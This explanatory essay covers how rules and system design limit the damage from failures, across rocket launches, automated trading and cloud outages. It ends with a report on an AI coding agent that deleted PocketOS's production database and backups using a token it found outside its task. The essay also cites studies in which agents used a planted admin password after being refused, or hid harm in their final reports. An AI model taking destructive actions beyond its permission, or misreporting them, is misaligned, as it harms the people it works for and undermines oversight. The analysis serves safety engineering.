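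In October 2025 the world's largest pilots' union told the FAA that rocket debris had a "high potential" to strike and destroy an airliner. The FAA told ProPublica that it limits the number of aircraft exposed, which makes a catastrophe "extremely improbable". Closing airspace in advance makes a strike less likely but not less severe, because a single large piece of debris could still destroy a full airliner.

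### The cost of the rules and the 2026 proposals

The FAA wrote Part 450 to simplify licensing. It took effect in March 2021, but launch companies complained that it did the opposite, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026). SpaceX argued in 2024 that the paperwork for a launch took longer than building the rocket.

The FAA's own figures partly support the companies. Its staff spent 10,747 hours in one year on six changes to a single licence, or about 1,800 hours per change. Another licence needed 13 changes, at about 530 hours each. A company that tests a new rocket by flying it, finding faults and altering it will need many such changes. But the failures of a rocket that keeps changing are hard to predict, so some of those hours probably went to useful checks.

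In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Transportation to reconsider Part 450. Five proposals followed in October 2026, mostly about paperwork and analysis methods. Three more, published on 9 November, directly affect the protection against disasters, as Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) explains.

One of the November proposals would let an operator switch off the abort system for one phase of a flight and switch it on again later. At present, an operator can stop relying on aborts only if they would make no material difference for the rest of the flight. There is a reasonable case for the change, since an abort system can destroy a healthy rocket by mistake, and leaving it on during a phase when it can't help anyone only adds risk. But the change would also create a new risk that the system doesn't come back on.

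Another proposal concerns the limit of 0.01 conditional expected casualties that applies when an operator uses flight abort. Some companies calculated one figure for aborted flights and another for flights that stray without an abort. The FAA wants a single average. Suppose the system aborts 90 per cent of flights with a certain failure, causing 0.002 casualties on average, and the other 10 per cent cause 0.05:

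0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0068

The average is within the limit, although the flights without an abort are at five times the limit. The FAA describes this as a clarification and expects it to save each operator $1,347, a tiny fraction of the cost of a launch.

The remaining proposal covers spacecraft that fall from orbit uncontrolled. Their operators could skip the conditional-casualty calculation if they showed that the craft would break up enough that no single event would be expected to injure several people. The FAA argues that the pieces would be spread over a huge and mostly empty area, and estimates that the change would save each applicant about 60 hours of engineering work. Comments on all three proposals close on 9 December 2026. The US Department of Transportation promises a larger overhaul in 2027 in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance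 in Commercial Space*.

The number of flights may matter more than any of these changes. The White House wants at least 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, compared with 178 launches in 2025, according to CNA's *US proposes space launch rule changes in potential boost for SpaceX*. The Department of Transportation expects 10,000 a year by 2035. The limit of 0.0001 expected casualties applies separately to each launch and each re-entry:

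- 1,000 a year: up to 0.1 expected casualties, or one every ten years
- 10,000 a year: up to one every year

Most flights probably use only part of their allowance but, as with the original MCAS, nothing limits the total across flights. The FAA did have a rolling limit intended to reduce the risk to aircraft from debris. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that the agency dropped that limit in October 2026.

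## Automated trading: order limits and warnings at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Limiting each action but not the total, as the FAA does for rocket launches, is a bigger problem in stock trading because a faulty program can send over a thousand orders a second. Since 2011, American stockbrokers have had to limit their total exposure as well as check each order. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup's London business in 2022 both had limits, but none that would automatically stop the total from growing too large.

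### The Market Access Rule

An investor normally trades on an exchange through a broker, a firm that is legally responsible for every order sent under its name. By 2009 some brokers let customers' computers send orders straight to the exchange without any checks. This "naked" access accounted for 38 per cent of American share trading, by one estimate.

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, and effectively banned the practice. In the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the document that introduced the rule, the agency estimated what a faulty program could do if nobody noticed for two minutes:

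- 1,000 orders per second × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders
- 120,000 orders × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

Like EPA's worst case for a chemical plant, the calculation leaves out how likely the failure is. But it depends on people noticing the failure within two minutes, and Knight took 45 minutes to stop its orders.

Under the rule, a broker's software must check every order before it reaches the exchange. It must reject orders that look like mistakes, either because their price or size is out of range or because they seem to repeat earlier orders. It must also reject any order that would take a customer over a credit limit, or the broker's own trading over a capital limit. The broker has to count each order towards these limits as soon as the order is sent. If only completed trades counted, as one commenter wanted, a firm could be far over its limit before the software reacted.

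The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer can't raise its own limit. The rule doesn't set amounts. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker should be able to show why it chose a limit and how that limit meaningfully reduces its exposure.

Most of the rule applied to share trading from July 2011. The SEC gave firms until 30 November 2011, eight months before Knight's failure, to comply with the part on credit and capital limits.

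### Old code on one server

Knight Capital handled about 10 per cent of all trading in shares listed on American exchanges. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, took customers' orders, divided them into smaller ones where necessary, and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. It is a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

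The router still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each customer order and stopped the smaller orders once the customer had the full amount. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the router but did not test whether Power Peg still worked properly.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it on a few servers at a time, which can limit the effects of a bad update. But a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

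On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because the counter was no longer there to stop it. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million.

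Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by over 10 per cent.

### The limits Knight had

Knight checked orders for mistakes at several points before they reached the router. These checks couldn't help, because the 212 customer orders were ordinary. Knight needed a check on the orders the router sent out, so that if customers had ordered 1,000 shares, the router could never buy more than 1,000 in total. A limit on the size of each order would have helped little, since the trades averaged only about 100 shares.

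The router had a price limit that blocked orders priced more than 9.5 per cent away from the market. But the limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of this kind.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. The account held trades that the company's systems could not match to a customer's order, so it was a good place for a limit. But Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop the router.

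The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost roughly $7 million if its losses were proportional to the positions. Knight could probably have built such a limit, because another part of its business already had one that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses grew too large.

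When the Market Access Rule came in, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another of Knight's systems traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders for a different reason. AECL had similarly corrected the Therac-25's faults one at a time.

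### Why staff took 45 minutes to stop the router

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that trades were building up in the account. The screen did not show the limits, so people had to remember them, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so it was hard to tell where these came from.

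Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and new orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have interrupted service to customers, but the technicians could have done it before they understood the fault.

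In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Knight's staff were trying to stop a faulty program, whereas at Citigroup a person made the mistake, and the software gave them several chances to correct it. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined Citigroup's London business a total of £61.6 million for poor trading controls. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the events.

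On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for working out the contents of such a basket was unavailable, so the trader used the order-entry system directly. It had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion, divided among 349 stocks.

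The trader checked the total in one field on the screen. The system should have calculated this total from the previous day's index price, but the price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them. A safer design would have blocked the order when the price was missing.

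At 8:56 a window opened with 711 alerts. Sixty-five were for hard limits, which the trader could not override, and the other 646 were warnings. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could cancel everything or click "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down. One warning, at the bottom of the list, concerned the total value of the basket, but it gave no figure because the price was missing.

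The hard limits removed the largest orders and let the others continue. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final window that showed the remaining total as about $196 billion. This was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits stopped them at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
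| The trading system suspended them after sales had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system was set to spread the sales over the day, so the orders did not all reach the market at once. At 9:07 the trader looked at a separate risk screen and saw that Citigroup's position was $800 million short when it should have been about $1 billion long. The trader found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

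The staff responsible for monitoring such trades did not find the error. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While prices fell, people on that desk phoned colleagues and checked the news to find out why. Another monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

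### A limit on each order but none on the basket

The main hard limit blocked any order for more than $2 billion of a single stock. With 349 stocks, a basket could in principle reach $698 billion without breaking it:

349 × $2 billion = $698 billion

The original MCAS had the same weakness. Since May 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the value of a whole basket of orders, which was $4 billion by 2022. The company had never added this limit in London, where it would have cancelled all 349 orders.

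Citigroup installed the $4 billion limit in London 11 days after the error. It also cut the limit for a single stock to $250 million. That limit alone would still allow a basket of 349 stocks to reach $87 billion.

The basket limit is much better, but $4 billion is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell and nearly three times what Citigroup actually sold. A trader could also enter several baskets in a row, and only a limit on their combined value, like the one the American rule requires for a whole firm, would guard against that.

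### Hard limits, warnings and trading halts

Exchanges add their own protection by halting trading in one stock or the whole market when prices move too far. A halt works no matter which firm made the mistake, or why. But it begins only after prices have moved, and the firm at fault is still left with the trades it has already made.

The table compares these controls in the two cases. The market-wide halt is assumed to stop all trading on an exchange if its main index falls by 7 per cent.

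| Control | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on each order | Little or nothing, because the trades were small | Stopped $248 billion of the $444 billion |
| Hard limit on the total | Would have stopped the router within seconds or minutes | Would have stopped the whole basket |
| Warnings | Stopped nothing, because staff did not read the emails | Stopped nothing, because the trader overrode them |
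| Market-wide halt | Probably nothing, because Knight bought some stocks and sold others | Nothing, because the index fell by only about 4 per cent |

Halts in individual stocks would have helped more in Knight's case, at least for the 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent. American exchanges introduced such halts in 2010, and the SEC mentions two halts that year that followed mistaken orders.

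Warnings are still useful for errors too small to reach a hard limit. A single message with the correct total might well have made Citigroup's trader stop. But traders there were used to dismissing alerts. After a smaller incident in 2020, one trader explained that the same alert window often appeared because of problems with market data. That year Citigroup's internal auditors found that nobody was checking whether traders had good reasons for overriding warnings. People who approve an AI agent's actions can also get used to dismissing warnings.

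### The cost of tight limits

A hard limit also blocks large legitimate orders, which can itself cause losses. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to move 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank. Citigroup planned to buy and sell the shares at the same closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order.

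Staff saw that the exchange had rejected the purchase, so they split it in two. The first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction in time. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the share price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The company later programmed its trading system to keep orders within each exchange's limit. Large trades could then go through in smaller pieces, but the exchange's limit therefore does little to restrict their total size.

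Limits on total exposure can be too tight, too. The SEC allows a broker to divide a customer's $1 million limit equally among five exchanges, but the broker can't then raise the $200,000 limit at one exchange, even if the customer has traded nothing at the other four. This keeps the total under $1 million even if the five systems don't communicate, but a customer who wants to trade on only one exchange can use only a fifth of the total limit.

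Some trading firms also place many orders and cancel most of them. Counting every order in full would overstate how much they are likely to trade, so the SEC lets brokers apply a discount based on past experience. The discount is reasonable as long as a firm's trading program behaves as it has in the past. Suppose 5 per cent of a firm's orders normally lead to trades, and its broker counts each order at 5 per cent of its value. A $100 million limit then allows $2 billion of open orders. If a fault causes all of them to trade, the firm's exposure will be 20 times the limit.

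Firms also need a way to adjust limits when conditions change. Citigroup's policy required a risk committee to approve changes to certain limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the maximum value in one price-quoting system about 985 times without the committee's approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes were increases, so most were probably harmless, but nobody independent judged which ones were safe.

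Duplicate checks also take time and effort, and firms may be tempted to remove them. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks in its order router because another system already ran them. A software bug also disabled the router's protection against repeated orders. That May the router turned one client's order into more than a million, at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert, because the disabled check would have produced it. An exchange noticed the problem, and Citigroup's technicians stopped the orders by hand.

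Another exception affected the $444 billion basket directly. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent to avoid suspending too many legitimate orders. Nobody reviewed the change for the next two years. On the morning of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5 per cent. If the increase had expired automatically after a month, someone would have had to justify renewing it.

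## Cloud services: dividing a system so that one fault reaches few customers

Like Citigroup's London business, Amazon added a hard limit only after someone made an input error. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage over the internet, and many companies keep their files in its S3 service. On 28 February 2017, an S3 engineer tried to remove a few servers from a part of the service that handled billing. The engineer had permission and was following an established procedure, but got one input wrong. The command removed many more servers than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*.

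The extra servers supported two other parts of S3 in the Northern Virginia region, an index of file locations and a system that allocated space for new files. Both lost so much capacity that Amazon had to restart them completely. It had not done this in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in the meantime. Customers couldn't fetch files for nearly three hours or store new ones for more than four. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) lists Slack and Trello among the affected services. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't properly update its own status page because the software for editing it also needed S3.

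Amazon then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a part of S3 below its minimum capacity. Suppose the index has 1,000 servers and needs 800. Removing ten a minute gives staff 20 minutes to notice a mistake, but if nobody notices, the index still fails. The minimum stops the removal after 200 servers even then. Because it limits the total removed, an engineer, or an AI agent with the same login, can't get past it by repeating a small command.

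### Cells

Amazon also brought forward a plan to divide the index into cells, which are separate copies of a service that each handle some of the customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to a ship's watertight compartments. AWS's customer guide *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures* defines cells as not sharing data with one another. If a service has ten equal cells and one fails, 90 per cent of requests go through as usual.

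Suppose a service with a million customers fails for one hour a year, a loss of a million customer-hours. If the operator splits the service into ten equal cells, and each fails for one hour a year at a different time, the total loss is the same, but at most 100,000 customers lose service at once. Like splitting an explosives store, this reduces the worst case but may not reduce the average.

Cells can also shorten an outage, because engineers can practise restarting a small cell. Restarting the whole S3 index as an exercise would have cut off every customer in the region. This works only if cells stay small, so a company that gains customers should add cells instead of enlarging the ones it has. AWS's guide lists letting cells grow without limit as a common mistake.

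Linhua Tang, an engineer at Huawei, treats the length of an outage as part of its blast radius. Tang's *Blast Radius Reduction for large-scale distributed systems* recommends tracking the longest recovery time instead of the mean. A service with 99 one-minute outages and one ten-hour outage has a mean recovery time of only seven minutes.

### Shuffle sharding

A customer's request that triggers a bug may crash the server that receives it, then each server that takes over the work, until none is left. An attacker can do the same by flooding the servers with traffic. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* works through an example with eight servers. If all eight serve everyone, one such customer can stop the whole service. If Amazon divides them into four fixed pairs, that customer can stop only one pair, but the quarter of customers who use that pair all lose service.

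Shuffle sharding also gives each customer two servers, but mixes the pairs. Eight servers make 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 different pairs. Suppose the faulty customer uses servers 1 and 4 and knocks out both:

- Pairs with both servers down: 1
- Pairs with one server down: 2 × 6 = 12
- Pairs with neither down: 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15

The table applies this to 2,800 customers, including the faulty one, spread evenly over the pairs.

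| What a customer loses | Customers with four fixed pairs | Customers with 28 mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both servers | 700 | 100 |
| One server | 0 | 1,200 |
| Neither | 2,100 | 1,500 |

The 1,200 customers in the middle row keep their service only if their software tries the second server when the first doesn't answer. If it picks one of the two at random and never tries the other, half of their requests fail. The share of all requests that fail is then 1/28 + ½ × 12/28 = 7/28, or a quarter, which is the same as with fixed pairs but spread over more customers. With retries, only 1 customer in 28 loses service.

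The calculation also assumes that only one customer is faulty at a time. Two faulty customers who share no servers would knock out four servers, and customers assigned to 6 of the 28 pairs would lose both their servers. An attacker who opened enough accounts could reach all eight servers.

Larger systems have far more combinations. Amazon developed the method for Route 53, its DNS service. DNS translates names, such as a website's, into numeric addresses. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. Amazon ensures that no two domains share more than two servers, so even if an attack overwhelms all four of one domain's servers, every other domain still has at least two.

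### Staged release and small experiments

Engineers also divide customers when they change software. In a staged release, a company sends a new version to a small group first, checks for problems and then moves on to larger groups. Cloudflare, whose network speeds up and filters traffic between websites and their visitors, starts with its own employees and then moves to customers who use its free service. If something goes wrong, its systems can restore the old version automatically. Starting with a small group limits the harm only if the fault appears before the next stage begins, so a release completed in a day will not contain a fault that takes a week to appear.

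Netflix, whose engineers developed chaos engineering, also limits the faults it causes on purpose to a few customers. To test whether people can still watch films when the recommendation system is down, an engineer should break it for a few viewers first and stop if they have trouble. A similar small experiment might have shown Amazon before 2017 how long an S3 index took to restart.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

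CrowdStrike, a security company, makes a program called Falcon that looks for attacks on customers' computers. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent out files describing new attack techniques separately, without staging their release or letting customers delay them.

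Version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's program, from February 2024, contained an error. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity, while the program supplied only 20. The company's tests and its first few files accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never had to look for it. On 19 July a new file required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing item and Windows crashed. The staged release of version 7.11 had not revealed the error, because the file that triggered it came five months later.

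CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. TechTarget reported that it still halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and at first staff had to fix them by hand. About 99 per cent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online after ten days. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of those 8.5 million machines and waited an hour, the file would probably have crashed about 85,000.

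The 8.5 million machines belonged to many organisations around the world, but they failed together because they all ran Falcon. Software is especially prone to such common-cause failures because every copy of a program has the same errors. Dividing a service into more cells won't help if a bad version of one shared file reaches them all, just as extra cooling pumps barely help a reactor if they share a power cable.

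CrowdStrike now tests each new file on a small group, then releases it to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon's DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services use. In Northern Virginia, Amazon ran three copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's DNS entries, each in a separate group of data centres, so that the updates would continue if one copy failed. All three edited the same entries. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of them interfered with each other on the night of 19 October:

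1. The first copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, then ran into long delays.
2. The second copy installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The first copy, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer list with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old list, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry in the region.

The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the three copies could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. Running three copies protected Amazon if one stopped, but it also made this fault possible, because the fault needed two copies working at different speeds.

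Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14. The system that starts new rented computers could not reach DynamoDB during the database outage, and when the connection returned, the system had such a large backlog that it stalled. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Once new computers started again, many received their network settings late, and the load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines, sometimes classed healthy equipment as broken and took it out of service.

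Amazon's divisions contained part of the damage. Computers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use the copies. But Redshift, another Amazon database service, checked the identities of some users in every region through Northern Virginia, so those users couldn't run queries for about an hour and a half.

Amazon plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks, much as it limited the S3 tool. In 2017 it promised to check its other operational tools for similar safeguards, but it may not have counted automatic health checks as one of those tools.

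### Cloudflare's two outages

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare's network stopped delivering much of its traffic for over two hours. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a file that helped its software tell people from bots. The file listed characteristics to look for, and Cloudflare sent a new version to every machine every few minutes to keep up with attackers. That morning a change to a database's permissions caused duplicate entries, which pushed the file from its usual 60 or so characteristics to over the software's limit of 200. The limit protected the machines' memory, but the software crashed instead of rejecting the file and keeping the old one.

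Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but that couldn't limit the harm because the file the database produced went to the whole network at once. A new file came out every five minutes, and it was bad if the part of the database that produced it already had the change. The service therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack.

Cloudflare was also moving customers to a new version of its traffic software. Both versions read the bad file. The new one returned errors, and the old one rated all traffic as coming from bots, so websites that blocked bots turned away real visitors. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare check that had failed too.

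The second outage came on 5 December, when Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. It began releasing one change in stages, found that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it, and turned the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a long-standing error in the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software, and websites accounting for about 28 per cent of the company's web traffic failed for some 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). The newer version didn't have the error, so running two versions limited the damage this time. After the November outage, Cloudflare had started work on releasing configuration changes in stages but had not finished it.

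### What "Fail Small" had changed by 2026

In December 2025 Cloudflare made this work its top priority under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small", and on 1 May 2026 it announced that the programme was complete. Cloudflare lists several changes:

- **Staged configuration:** A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes gradually, watches for trouble and restores the old settings if necessary.
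- **Keeping the last good file:** If the software can't read a new file, it goes on using the old one where possible.
- **Separate groups of customers:** Workers, the service that runs customers' own programs, now has several independent copies. One handles only free customers, who receive changes first.
- **Emergency access:** Engineers have backup ways into 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026.

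Cloudflare believes these changes would have prevented both outages. That seems plausible for the November file, which the software would now refuse, but the claim is the company's own. Cloudflare says "most" internal configuration changes go out gradually, so some can presumably still reach every server at once. It also reports that a configuration error in January 2026, while the work was under way, leaked internet routing information from a router in Miami.

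If there is no old file to fall back on, Cloudflare has to choose between letting all traffic through and blocking it. For the bot filter it chose to let traffic through, the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default. A news site would probably rather let in a few bots than block all its readers, but a bank might not want its login page to work without protection. Cloudflare said in December that some services would likely let customers choose.

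The staged approach also slows down urgent security updates. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare built fast ways to send updates because attackers move quickly, and everyone else stays unprotected while a company tests a fix on a small group. But Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needed to change its whole network almost instantly. Testing on a small group for even a few minutes would have revealed faults like those of July 2024 and December 2025, which appeared almost at once.

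### The cost of division

Dividing servers into separate groups requires more spare capacity. If eight servers share all the work and one breaks, each of the others takes on a seventh more, so all eight can normally run at up to 87.5 per cent of their capacity. If the servers are in fixed pairs, a pair that loses one server loses half its capacity (Conf42 2021, a talk on the method). The remaining server has to do twice as much work, so each server can safely run at no more than 50 per cent.

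Shuffle sharding needs less spare capacity because each server shares customers with many others. If a faulty customer disables two of the eight servers and everyone else retries, each remaining server takes on about 29 per cent more work, so all eight can normally run at up to 78 per cent of capacity. AWS says the method usually costs nothing extra. That is fair for a company that already has enough spare capacity, but less so for one that runs its servers nearly full.

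Data is harder to divide than computing work. Tang asks whether a company with 100 GB of frequently used data in fast memory could split it into 1 GB for each of 100 cells. If customers in every cell need all of the data, each cell has to store a full copy, for a total of 10,000 GB. Staff also have to update and monitor 100 systems and find a way to move customers between them. Tang considers cells "definitely NOT" suitable for small systems.

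Some parts remain common to every cell. In AWS's design, customers connect to a routing layer, which sends each of them to the right cell. If that layer fails, nobody can reach any cell, even those that still work. Engineers can keep the layer simple and change it rarely, but they can't easily remove it. The tools that staff use to manage the cells are often shared too, and a single administrator login for all the cells undoes the division. Backups can be lost to the same fault as the data they copy, as happened to PocketOS in April 2026.

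## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers were using, and the backups stored beside it. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 24 April date appears in the AI Incident Database's entry on the *Railway API*. Some reports give 25 April, the day PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account.

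### What each source can establish

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the service, when it found credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. In a file unrelated to its task, it found a token, a string of characters that lets a program log in. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway commands. Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway asked for no confirmation.

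Railway confirmed the central facts. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the request and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API deleted volumes at once, with no way to undo it. But Railway could see only the request that reached its servers. The staging task and the search for a token happened on PocketOS's side, so the evidence for them comes mainly from Crane.

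Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited, but Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, a single project, or one environment within a project, such as staging. PocketOS had a token for the whole account, and he concedes that Railway's process made this kind the easiest to create. Crane seems to have been wrong that nothing narrower existed, but the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a program can act, and he doesn't mention one that would allow changes to domains but not deletions.

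The only evidence of the agent's reasons is the explanation it wrote when Crane asked for one. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every rule it was given. This may be accurate, but a language model can produce a convincing explanation of an action without a reliable record of what led to it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents and ran current models through them. In 77 of 136 harmful runs by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

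One of the rules the agent quoted also didn't quite apply. It banned destructive git commands, which change the stored history of a program's code, unless the user asked for them, but deleting a volume is not a git command. The agent treated the rule as covering any destructive action only after the data was gone, though that broader reading is surely what the rule's writer would have wanted.

### The permissions that set the damage

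An account-wide token works in every workspace its owner belongs to. If PocketOS had other volumes on Railway, the agent could have deleted those too.

The table takes each permission separately and asks what the worst outcome would have been if only that one had been narrower.

| What was missing | The narrower version | Worst outcome for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on actions | The token can only manage domains | Customers can't reach the service, or an attacker with the token sends them to a fake site |
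| Separation of test and production | The token works only in staging | Loss of the test data |
| Confirmation | A person must approve each deletion | Loss of everything, if the person approves by mistake |
| Separate backups | A daily copy that this token can't delete | Loss of up to a day's bookings, and an outage during the repair |
| Undo | The API waits 48 hours before deleting | Loss of everything, if nobody notices in time |

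Limiting the actions the token allowed would have protected the data most directly. Restricting the token to one environment might not have helped, because it would have had to work in production if Crane needed it for the live service's domains. A staging token also protects production only if the two environments don't share a volume, and the agent wrote that it had not checked whether they did.

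Confirmation makes a mistaken deletion less likely but doesn't reduce the most damage one could do. In OpenAI's terms, it reduces what the agent can complete alone. An agent can type a volume's name as easily as a person can, so Crane wants a confirmation that the agent can't complete, such as a text message. Wang and colleagues tested confirmation on five models with a simulated user who approved only what the task required, and the models caused no harm in 135 runs. That user never made a mistake, though, and one model's task completion rate fell from 40 per cent to 26 per cent.

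On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer with two conflicting volumes made the same mistake, deleting the wrong one through the same API command. In the customer's forum thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour period for undoing deletions applied only on the company's website. Railway therefore knew, before any agent was involved, that its API lacked this protection and that a customer had lost production data as a result.

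### Tokens left where agents can find them

PocketOS had not given the agent the token for its task, but the agent's real access included whatever it could reach by reading other files, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's example of O'Hara and file X. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested a similar situation with small models that run on a laptop. They gave each agent a login with few permissions and left an administrator's password in one of the database tables. Qwen3.5-9B saw the password in 70 runs and used it in 20 of them. Gemma-4-12B saw it in 34 runs and used it in 4. The agents mostly used the password after the database had refused a command. Two other models rarely saw it. Large commercial models may behave differently.

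Long-lived credentials of this kind are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, which lets a user grant an application specific permissions. A survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the same protocol, of which 2,117 were still valid.

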